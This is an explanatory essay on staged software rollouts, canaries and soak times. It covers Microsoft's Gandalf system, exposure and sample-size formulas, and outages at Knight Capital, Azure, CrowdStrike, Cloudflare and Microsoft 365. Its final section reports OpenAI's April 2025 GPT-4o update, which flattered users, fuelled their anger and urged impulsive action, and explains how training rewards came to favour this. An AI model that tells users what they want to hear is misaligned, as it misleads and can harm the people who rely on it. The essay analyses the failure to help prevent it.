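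It first groups similar error messages into more than 2,000 fault types. For each type, it forecasts the hourly count from the past 30 days and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. The threshold has to be strict because checking 2,000 types every hour makes 48,000 comparisons a day. Chance alone would produce about 2,400 flags a day at the usual 5% significance level, but about three at four standard deviations if the counts follow a normal distribution.

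Next, Gandalf has to work out which update caused the fault, if any did. About 45% of server clusters receive several updates in one day. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component updated there before the fault. It counts as a veto for every component updated there afterwards, since an update cannot cause an earlier fault. The score for a component is

S = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

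Pᵢ is the number of votes in the first 1, 24 or 72 hours after the update, or in the whole period since it, and B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before it. The weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1 respectively, and the sum includes only periods with more votes than vetoes. Suppose 20 machines crash two hours after update X and 50 hours after update Y, with no such crashes earlier. X has votes in three periods and scores (4 + 2 + 1) × log 21. Y has votes in two and scores (2 + 1) × log 21, so X is the main suspect.

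Gandalf also compares updated machines with unchanged ones. It calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received the suspect update, and rules out the update if the share is below 80%. In one case, faults appeared on more than 200 clusters around the time of an operating-system update, but the cause was defective firmware.

This comparison is most useful early in a rollout. When 1% of machines have the update, only about 1% of the machines with an unrelated fault will have it, far below the threshold. Once 90% of machines have the update, that share rises to about 90%, so the check can no longer rule out the update as the cause.

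### The decision to stop

In the last step, a classifier trained on past rollouts outputs a "go" or "no-go" decision based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects. After a no-go, the deployment system halts the rollout and the responsible team receives a ticket with the evidence. The release manager can then roll the update back.

Gandalf runs a fast analysis and a slow one. The fast one covers the hour before and after each update and gives a decision in about five minutes, which is enough to detect most catastrophic faults. The slow one covers 30 days, takes about three hours, and is needed for delayed faults. In one case, a network update in the canary stage made machines crash 24 to 72 hours later because the script that upgraded their firmware had skipped one version of the hardware.

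People can overrule Gandalf's decisions. When an update to the service that allocates computing resources caused failures in a different component, Gandalf blocked the rollout in the canary regions. The team said the failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager bypassed the block. After Gandalf blocked the rollout again in the pilot regions, the team investigated and found that its update was at fault. The bypass let the fault reach real customers, but the pilot stage limited the damage, and the team had deployed a fix by the time those customers complained.

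Gandalf can attribute a failure to the wrong update when the fault has no immediate effect. One faulty update deleted a folder, which caused no problems until a later operating-system update needed the folder and failed. Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. Stopping that update would have removed the trigger but not the underlying fault.

Engineers can still take hours to trace an outage to its source. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 29 September 2026 that affected Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, in the Sweden Central region. At 09:38 UTC, engineers began deploying an update to an internal service. The deployment cleared the service's caches, and traffic to another service it relied on rose to about 20 times normal. Customers saw errors from 10:03. By 11:21 engineers were reviewing recent changes to Azure OpenAI,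 but they did not link the outage to the internal service until 16:30, half an hour after it had ended.

### Gandalf's record

Li and colleagues report precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of real faults that the system caught. They say the evaluation lasted eight months but date it from January to November 2018.

Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that run customers' programs, with 92.4% precision. Its reported recall of 100% means no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller faults without lowering that figure.

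For the services that create and manage those machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two alarms were false, so its precision was 37/39, or 94.9%. It missed two real faults, so its recall by the usual definition was also 37/39. The researchers report a recall of 99.8%, apparently because they counted the two misses as a share of all deployments.

Gandalf blocked 99.2% of the suspicious rollouts on customers' machines before they reached full production. It also cut the time to update all of Azure by more than half, because teams no longer had to settle every suspicious alert by e-mail. These are good results, although they come from the team that built the system.

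Gandalf still depends on engineers' judgement. They can give each fault type a weight from 0 to 100, and nearly half of the types had a non-default weight. When the researchers removed the custom weights for new fault types in a test on rollouts from early 2019, recall fell by 73.2%. Gandalf also relies on faults appearing in the logs. It missed one of its two undetected faults because the logs were incomplete, and logs usually record a request to a language model as successful even when the answer is wrong.

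### How much damage staging prevents

Suppose a faulty update does harm at a rate of h per day when every system runs it, and proportionally less when fewer do. If a share s₁ runs it for time t₁, then a share s₂ for time t₂, and so on until someone removes it, the total harm is

h × (s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + …)

The table compares two release schedules. The first has one day each at 1%, 10% and 50%, followed by full release. The second is an immediate full release, like CrowdStrike's release of a faulty security update in 2024. Exposure is measured in days of full release.

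| Fault removed after | Staged exposure | Immediate exposure | Staged harm as a share of immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 2 days | 0.11 | 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 days | 0.61 | 3 | 20% |
| 7 days | 4.61 | 7 | 66% |
| 30 days | 27.61 | 30 | 92% |

This schedule never saves more than 2.39 days of full exposure, because all the saving comes in the first three days.

The table also overstates the benefit of staging, because it uses the same fault-removal time for staged and full releases. A small canary produces fewer failures per hour, so the operator takes longer to notice the fault. Suppose the operator recognises a fault after 100 failed requests, and a full release causes 1,000 failures an hour. Recognition then takes six minutes after a full release and ten hours with a 1% canary, but 100 requests fail before the fault is recognised in both cases.

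Staging reduces only the failures that occur while the operator responds. Both the full release and the canary cause 100 failures before the response begins. If a rollback takes an hour, the full release causes another 1,000 failures and the canary another 10, for totals of 1,100 and 110. If it takes one minute, the totals are about 117 and 100.

Staging may not help at all with rarer faults. If a full release causes 100 failures a day, the operator recognises the fault at the hundredth failure, after one day. On the staged schedule, the first three days produce 1 + 10 + 50 = 61 failures, and the hundredth comes about nine hours into the full release. By then every system is running the faulty update, and the operator has learned of the fault 2.39 days later than with an immediate release. Catching this fault at the 1% stage would require a soak time of 100 days.

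An operator may need fewer failures to detect a fault in a canary than in a full release, because they can compare the canary with unchanged systems that handle similar traffic on the same day. After a full release, they can compare the new version only with earlier days, when traffic may have been different.

### How many requests a comparison needs

To detect a small rise in the error rate, the operator needs roughly this many requests in each group:

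n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the normal error rate and δ is the rise. The formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. For the earlier rise from 1% to 1.1%, n is 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001², or about 158,000. Detecting a rise to 1.2% takes only about 40,000 requests, because doubling δ divides n by four. At Gandalf's threshold of four standard deviations, the 16 becomes about 47, so the operator needs almost three times as many requests.

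If a service handles a million requests a day, a 1% canary needs 16 days to collect 158,000 requests. On the three-day schedule, the new version reaches that number about two hours into the 50% stage, after giving roughly 158 extra wrong answers. Catching the problem then would keep the harm small, but it requires someone to grade every answer.

If the operator can grade only one answer in a hundred, the new version has to handle 15.8 million requests, which takes about 18 days. The last system will have left the old version 15 days earlier, so there will be no unchanged group to compare with. The operator could keep a few systems on the old version for longer, but those systems would take just as long to collect enough graded answers.

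### Knight Capital: old code on one server in eight

A staged rollout creates its own hazard, because different versions run at the same time and one may misread data that another has sent or stored. Mismatches between components were the most common faults that Gandalf caught. In some cases, an updated component had to work with older hardware or software that nobody had tested it with. In others, the updated component broke a rule that other components relied on.

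Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a staged rollout left old code on one server. The main source is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

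From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers each day, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. The staged installation did not reveal the mistake, presumably because the exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August and no customer orders carried the flag before then.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 per order.

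The exposure formula would have been badly wrong here. Only an eighth of the servers had the fault, but nothing limited the harm each could do. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.

Knight's engineers then made the problem worse by rolling the seven good servers back to the old code. Incoming orders still carried the flag with its new meaning, so Power Peg began to run on those servers too. An operator takes a similar risk by rolling back a language model but keeping a new system prompt, because the old model may never have run with that prompt.

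Knight had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The SEC concluded that a check by a second technician could have prevented the loss. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an article on the web engineering blog Kitchen Soap, warns against reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The warning is reasonable, because the order lists missing controls but doesn't explain why the technician missed the server or why removing the new code seemed sensible at the time. A second technician working from the same incomplete list might have missed the same server, much as both mechanics on Eastern's flight 855 missed the seals. A program that compared the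 code on all eight servers would have been a stronger check.

### Azure Front Door: a fault that appeared after the checks

Azure Front Door is a network of servers at more than 210 sites that receives internet traffic and passes it to customers' websites. It is designed to keep working if it loses a server, a site or a region. On 29 October 2025 it failed worldwide, disrupting Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, according to InfoQ (2025), a technology news site. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice from one affected company, dates the outage from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, nearly eight and a half hours. ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, observed that a configuration change had stopped servers across the network from loading properly. The many sites gave little protection because they all received the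 same configuration.

According to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), Microsoft's account of the repairs, the service released different kinds of change at different speeds. New code took two to three weeks to roll out, and security data took more than 12 hours. Customers' changes to their own settings spread worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, because customers expect them to take effect quickly. These changes still passed through a canary and several waves, with a health check at each stage.

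The control system translates customers' settings into data that the servers can use. On 29 October, a sequence of changes across two versions of the control system produced data that the servers could not process safely. When a release takes weeks, one customer's settings have time to pass through both versions. Testing each version alone would not reveal a fault that occurs only when settings pass through both.

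Each server loaded the new data, used it to handle traffic and reported success. It then cleared away the old data, and a bug in that step crashed the process that controlled the whole server. By then, the configuration had passed every stage. If a ten-minute rollout has five equal stages, for example, the first check will miss any fault that takes more than two minutes to appear.

The rollout had also overwritten the "last known good" copy, which the system keeps for automatic rollback, with the faulty configuration, so an automatic rollback would have restored the fault. Restarting a crashed server meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

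Earlier that month, on 7 October, the same checks had stopped bad data from another bug in the control system from spreading. Two days later, engineers bypassed the checks while cleaning up the data by hand. The data reached the next stage and crashed some of the servers, affecting about 6% of service in Europe and 16% in Africa.

After the second outage, Microsoft slowed the release of customers' settings so that it takes about 45 minutes, and made servers finish all processing before they report success. Tiwari and colleagues say that this kind of fault now shows within 10 seconds at every stage. Detecting faults sooner is better than relying on a longer soak, because it protects the canary without making customers wait.

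Microsoft also planned to add a separate process to each server, called the Food Taster, which loads every new configuration before the main process does. If a configuration crashes the Food Taster, the rest of the server is unaffected. However, the Food Taster handles no customer traffic, so it can't reveal a fault that only traffic triggers. For some of its own critical services, Microsoft set up a second group of Front Door servers that run a day-old configuration and can take over if a new configuration fails within a day.

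### A redundant pair updated too quickly

Updating a redundant pair one instance at a time can also fail to prevent an outage if the first instance is declared healthy too soon. On 30 September 2026, Azure was updating the gateways that connect customers' private networks to its data centres. Each gateway has redundant instances, and the update is supposed to reach the second only when the first is working again. According to Microsoft, the health check passed instances that had restarted but had not yet recovered their routing information. The update then proceeded to the second instance, and some gateways lost their connections because neither instance could route traffic.

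The gateways recovered after about 30 minutes by loading their last known good configurations. This worked because the saved copies were still sound, unlike those at Front Door.

The updates were also no longer staggered across regions. Azure had paused them, and when the pause expired, many resumed within a short period. As the gateways restarted, they all requested their configurations from shared control services that a recent change had already slowed down, and the requests overloaded those services. Monitoring detected the first connection problems at 20:43 UTC, but engineers did not pause the updates until 21:45. Microsoft is changing the process so that paused updates resume in stages, and expects to finish a stricter health check for the gateways by March 2027.

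## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: updates that reached every machine at once

Azure Front Door rolled out customers' settings in stages, although its health checks came too early. Some security companies have sent new data to every machine at once to block new attacks before they spread. A CrowdStrike file sent this way crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, and a Cloudflare file disrupted websites around the world in November 2025.

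### CrowdStrike's content file

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on their computers to detect attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company ships program code and machine-learning models in new versions of the sensor. It tests each version on its own computers, then releases it to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers can also keep some of their machines one or two versions behind.

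CrowdStrike also sends Rapid Response Content, data files that specify which patterns of behaviour the sensor should look for. It classed these files as configuration data, not code. An automatic checker called the Content Validator examined each new file, and CrowdStrike then released it to all sensors at once. The option to stay two versions behind applied only to the sensor itself, so even customers who chose it received the newest data immediately.

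In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks on the channels that Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in this version between the new feature's definition, which listed 21 input fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. In the tests and in the first four sets of patterns, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

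On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The Content Validator approved that set because its checks were also written for 21 values. The sensor then looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory past the end. Part of the sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so this error crashed Windows itself.

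CrowdStrike released the February code in stages, and it then ran for 142 days without trouble. The staged rollout could not reveal the mismatch because no file had yet triggered it. The July file did trigger it, but CrowdStrike did not stage that file's release. Staging it would probably have revealed the mismatch, since a computer with the file crashed the next time Windows reported a message of the relevant kind.

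Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The economic damage was large because many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. A spare Windows server was little use to such an organisation if the spare also ran Falcon and was online that morning. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, so organisations with a mix of operating systems had some protection.

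### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been offline but did not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor keeps its content files on the computer's disk, and its kernel driver starts early in the boot process to catch malware that also starts early. A crashed computer could therefore restart, load the same file and crash again before it could fetch a corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes the affected machines as stuck in reboot loops.

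Staff had to apply the repair to each computer by hand unless they could find a way to automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft released a tool for starting crashed machines from a USB drive. It took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to be online again, compared with the number before the update. (That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.)

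Every machine that received the file needed its own repair, however quickly CrowdStrike withdrew it, so staging is more valuable here than in the Azure examples, where a rollback ended the harm. If CrowdStrike had spread the release evenly over 24 hours and still taken 78 minutes to stop it, only about 5% of the machines, or 460,000, would have crashed.

CrowdStrike has since added a canary and further rollout stages for content files, with a soak time at each, and lets customers choose when and where to install the files. It also made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, which is a useful second defence because it works even if a bad file gets through every stage.

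### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare's network passes internet traffic to its customers' websites and blocks attacks. One of its services, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to judge whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A feature file lists the traits of a request that the model considers. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network within minutes so that the model could keep up with new bots.

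On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on this database. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the query did not specify which set of tables it wanted, so with the new permissions it returned duplicate entries. The proxy, the program that handles each request, had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used only about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit, and the proxy crashed instead of rejecting the file. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of entries must have more than tripled. Cloudflare says only that it more than doubled.)

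The fault was in the ordinary software around the model. The model worked as before, with unchanged weights, so testing its accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which misled the engineers looking for the cause. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, and a good file otherwise. Every five minutes the whole network received one or the other, so it kept recovering and failing again. Internal faults rarely behave like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to fail at about the same time, and some engineers took this as further evidence.

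At Cloudflare, each part of the database could supply the file for the entire network. If a quarter of the database had the new permissions, every user would be at risk about a quarter of the time, whereas an ordinary staged rollout would put about a quarter of users at risk. Engineers also had no unaffected group of proxies to compare with the failing ones, so they would have had to compare the files and check which part of the database had produced each one.

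Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Engineers were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the test detected the problem. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent out an old one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

### Two versions of the proxy

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy at the time, so two versions were in service. The new version returned error pages. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots could have turned away real visitors.

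The old proxy's failure was milder for most customers but harder to notice, because a score of zero looks like an ordinary output of the model. An operator who monitored only error pages would have concluded that the old proxy was healthy.

At 13:05, before anyone had found the cause, engineers switched two of Cloudflare's internal services to the old version, which reduced the number of errors. Even this limited diversity helped, although both versions had received the same bad file.

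### The December outage

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, while it was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its engineers were gradually raising the amount of each request that the proxy could inspect, from 128 KB to 1 MB (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they decided to turn it off.

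They did this through a separate system that changes settings across the whole network within seconds. The command used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the old proxy for years. Websites that used both the old proxy and a common set of security rules returned errors for about 25 minutes. These sites accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

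The new proxy did not have the bug, so customers already using it were unaffected. In November, the new proxy had returned errors. Finishing the move before December would have prevented this outage, but a bug in the new proxy could then have affected every customer.

After the November outage, Cloudflare listed more global kill switches among its planned improvements. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes the irony that a system meant to improve reliability caused the next outage. A kill switch has to act everywhere at once if a rule is blocking all traffic. But the testing tool didn't affect customers and was only hindering the engineers' work, so they could have turned it off gradually with almost no downside.

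Cloudflare had already planned to stop single updates from causing such widespread damage, but had not finished the work. After the second outage, it halted all changes to its network until it had better rollback systems.

### Cloudflare's reforms

Cloudflare completed this programme, called "Code Orange: Fail Small", in 2026. The main new component is Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it gradually. It monitors the network during the release and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. Teams can use it for data files like the one in November and for individual settings like the one in December. Cloudflare says that most internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly.

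The company also changed how its software handles data it cannot read. A server now keeps using the last good file. If that file is unavailable, the server either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, depending on what engineers chose in advance for that service. For Bot Management, they chose to let traffic through, which keeps websites online but can let bots in.

Keeping the last good file works only if the server can detect a bad one. A file with too many features is easy to reject. If the file had the correct number of features but described one wrongly, the server would load it and the model would give less accurate scores. Snapstone might catch this in the early stages, but only if its monitoring covers the scores as well as crashes and error pages.

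Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. The system that runs customers' own programs has several copies, one of which serves only customers on the free plan. New versions go to this copy first and reach the most critical customers last. The company started more than 50 releases of this system in one week, so gradual releases can still be frequent.

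Free customers are a convenient group to receive updates first, but they may not be representative. A fault that depends on heavy traffic or complicated settings could go unnoticed among them and appear only when the update reaches large companies. Releasing to free customers first also puts most of the risk on people who have no contract under which to complain.

Cloudflare's engineers could lose access to their repair tools during an outage, because those tools ran on Cloudflare's own network. The company created backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both 2025 outages. That seems likely, since both faults caused immediate errors that monitoring could detect.

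### The cost of waiting

A slower release leaves some machines unprotected for longer. The attackers Cloudflare defends against change their methods quickly, so a bot filter updated a week late would be of limited use. CrowdStrike had a similar reason for sending out new patterns quickly. The best release speed depends on how the danger of a faulty update compares with that of an attack.

Suppose that an operator releases an update evenly over τ hours. Let b be the chance that the update is faulty, D the loss if all the machines fail, and d the number of hours the operator needs to notice a fault and stop the release. By then, a share d/τ of the machines has the update, so the expected loss from a fault is bDd/τ. Let A be the hourly loss from attacks while all the machines are unprotected. On average half of them are unprotected during the release, so the loss from attacks is Aτ/2. The total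 expected loss is

bDd/τ + Aτ/2

A longer release reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

τ = √(2bDd/A)

The formula is valid only when τ exceeds d, because otherwise every machine has the update before the operator can stop it. An immediate release has an expected loss of bD, and the gradual release has a lower expected loss only if τ is more than twice d.

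The figures in this example are invented. One update in 10,000 is faulty, a failure of all the machines would cost $5 billion, the operator needs one hour to stop a release, and attacks cost $10,000 an hour while no machine has the update. The formula gives a release time of 10 hours.

| Release time | Expected loss from a fault | Loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
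| 2 hours | $250,000 | $10,000 | $260,000 |
| 10 hours | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 24 hours | $21,000 | $120,000 | $141,000 |
| 72 hours | $7,000 | $360,000 | $367,000 |

Releasing the update over three days is only slightly better than releasing it at once. If attackers are already using the flaw widely and A is $1 million an hour, the formula gives one hour, which is no longer than d. The operator should then release the update immediately and accept the risk of a fault.

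The sooner an operator can detect and stop a faulty update, the faster it can release updates. If the operator in the example can stop a release in six minutes instead of an hour, the best release time falls from 10 hours to about three, and the total expected loss falls from $100,000 to about $32,000. But if a fault takes 100 days to appear, the formula gives a release time of about 20 days. Almost every faulty update would reach all the machines before anyone noticed, so an immediate release would be cheapest.

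The formula treats all machines alike, but an operator who starts with the least important machines, as Cloudflare does, leaves the most important ones unprotected longest. The formula also omits the time spent testing before the release begins. Skipping tests gets the update out sooner but raises b.

Some updates are much less urgent than others. The July 2024 file was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike's reports do not describe an attack that it had to stop that day, so even releasing it over several hours would probably have done little harm. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. However, some attacks go unnoticed, and operators cannot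 always tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency within about a week. Several officials and security experts suspected that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix flaws that AI tools had found.

According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, said AI was putting companies and agencies under pressure to patch flaws immediately, "often all at once". Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said patching was causing short-term disruption. But Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

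The theory is plausible. The Business Times reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a company that sells automated security testing, told the newspaper that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. More patches with less testing should mean more failures, even if most patches work. But with so many patches, almost any outage will come soon after one, whether or not the patch caused it.

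The table shows the various explanations the organisations gave. Microsoft's comes from its own incident report, and the others come from Mother Jones and from Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026), a running list of the failures.

| Organisation | Disruption | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services, for about a day | Dormant fault in a July update |
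| FAA | Nationwide halt to departures, with about 12,500 flights cancelled | Routers in Texas and Arkansas flooded the systems with data, for reasons not yet announced |
| JPMorgan Chase | Slow transactions | Software bug in the bank's own hardware |
| Apple | iCloud and the App Store | Software update |
| NSA | Classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

Only the NSA's outage had a public link to an AI-found flaw, according to Mother Jones. Clayton said the agency had been installing patches for a vulnerability that researchers had discovered with much help from AI. This fits the agency's own mention of scheduled maintenance, since agencies often install patches then. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that multiple patches were to blame, according to Singh in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Apple's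 outage followed an update, but the explanation does not connect that update with a security flaw.

### Microsoft's July fault

Microsoft gave the most detailed explanation, but it does not fit the theory well. In July, to fix an earlier problem, the company had updated the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes its statement that the update rolled out over several weeks. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without visible trouble.

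The update contained a latent fault. Under some conditions, many tasks on a server waited for the same resource, and the queue used up the server's processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that Microsoft's load tests missed the fault because they focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

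According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three conditions together triggered the fault on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from Teams had moved to the gateway that also handles e-mail, and North American use was at its daily peak. About 14% of capacity was offline, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic, even before the Teams traffic arrived. Microsoft says its systems could normally cope with all three conditions at once.

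When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent that server's users to others, which had the same fault and now had to carry more load. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives this as the figure for North America. The shared fault and the cascade made each other worse. The remaining servers could probably have handled the extra load if their software had been sound, though the fault might have stayed hidden if the load had not increased.

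Redundancy helped start the failure, because Teams had moved to the e-mail gateway as a backup after a problem with its own gateway. Microsoft runs two gateways of different designs, and this diversity later helped with the recovery. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that Teams and the file services could switch away from the faulty gateway and so recovered earlier than e-mail, which could not. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage, but they failed because of a separate problem that Microsoft did not describe at first.

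Normal rollback was little help because the faulty change was months old. Engineers had to identify it, write a new update to reverse it, and restart each server twice. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the servers that came back, so engineers repaired large blocks of servers together, sometimes more than half a region at a time. This carried the same risk as any fast release, but most of the service was already down, so a further failure would have done much less harm.

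Microsoft plans to divide the gateway into smaller sections and change where Teams traffic goes after a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). These measures should limit the damage from a fault that testing misses. Load tests on the newer servers might have found the fault behind this outage before July.

Haste seems unlikely to have caused the outage. A rushed change should have been recent or have skipped the normal stages, but this one was about four months old and had taken weeks to roll out. Microsoft also ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista. Patching could still have played a smaller part if the planned maintenance was for patching, but none of the accounts includes the reason for the maintenance. The theory remains open for the FAA and JPMorgan until they publish what changed on the affected systems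 before the failures.

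## GPT-4o in April 2025: a fault that the test users liked

A change in a language model's manner may be harder to recognise as a failure than a crash or an error page, especially if users enjoy it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

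### From training to rollback

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them in one model. During part of the training, the model writes answers and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI tests the finished model on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and has experienced staff talk to it at length. It also runs an A/B test, which was the canary for the April update. In this test, a small number of users get the new version, and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

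*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates for the update and tested with users the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, later known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

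OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff then monitored it for two days. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The two days of monitoring served partly as a soak time, but every user already had the update.

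### Why the update passed

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to use | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | Positive |

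None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this work part of the release process. The risk was already well known. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study found that preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer, often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over an accurate one that contradicted the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

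Accounts of the experts' warning differ. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

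OpenAI launched the update because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and the A/B test over the experts. That is probably right, but it is easier to see in hindsight. If the experts found something slightly off about most candidate updates, giving them a veto would have blocked good ones too, and OpenAI has not published how often their earlier warnings were correct.

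The checks were also less independent than they looked. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test judged the result by the same kind of rating. Users' preference for agreement was therefore a coupling factor between training and testing. The experts, who judged the model in a different way, were the ones who noticed a problem.

### How separate changes can combine

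The candidate changes included ones involving user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a simplified example, suppose that flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 3 points, and that each of three changes adds 1.2 points for flattery. With any one change, flattery still lowers the total score by 1.8 points, and with any two by 0.6, so training discourages it. With all three, flattery raises the total score by 0.6 points, and training begins to encourage it.

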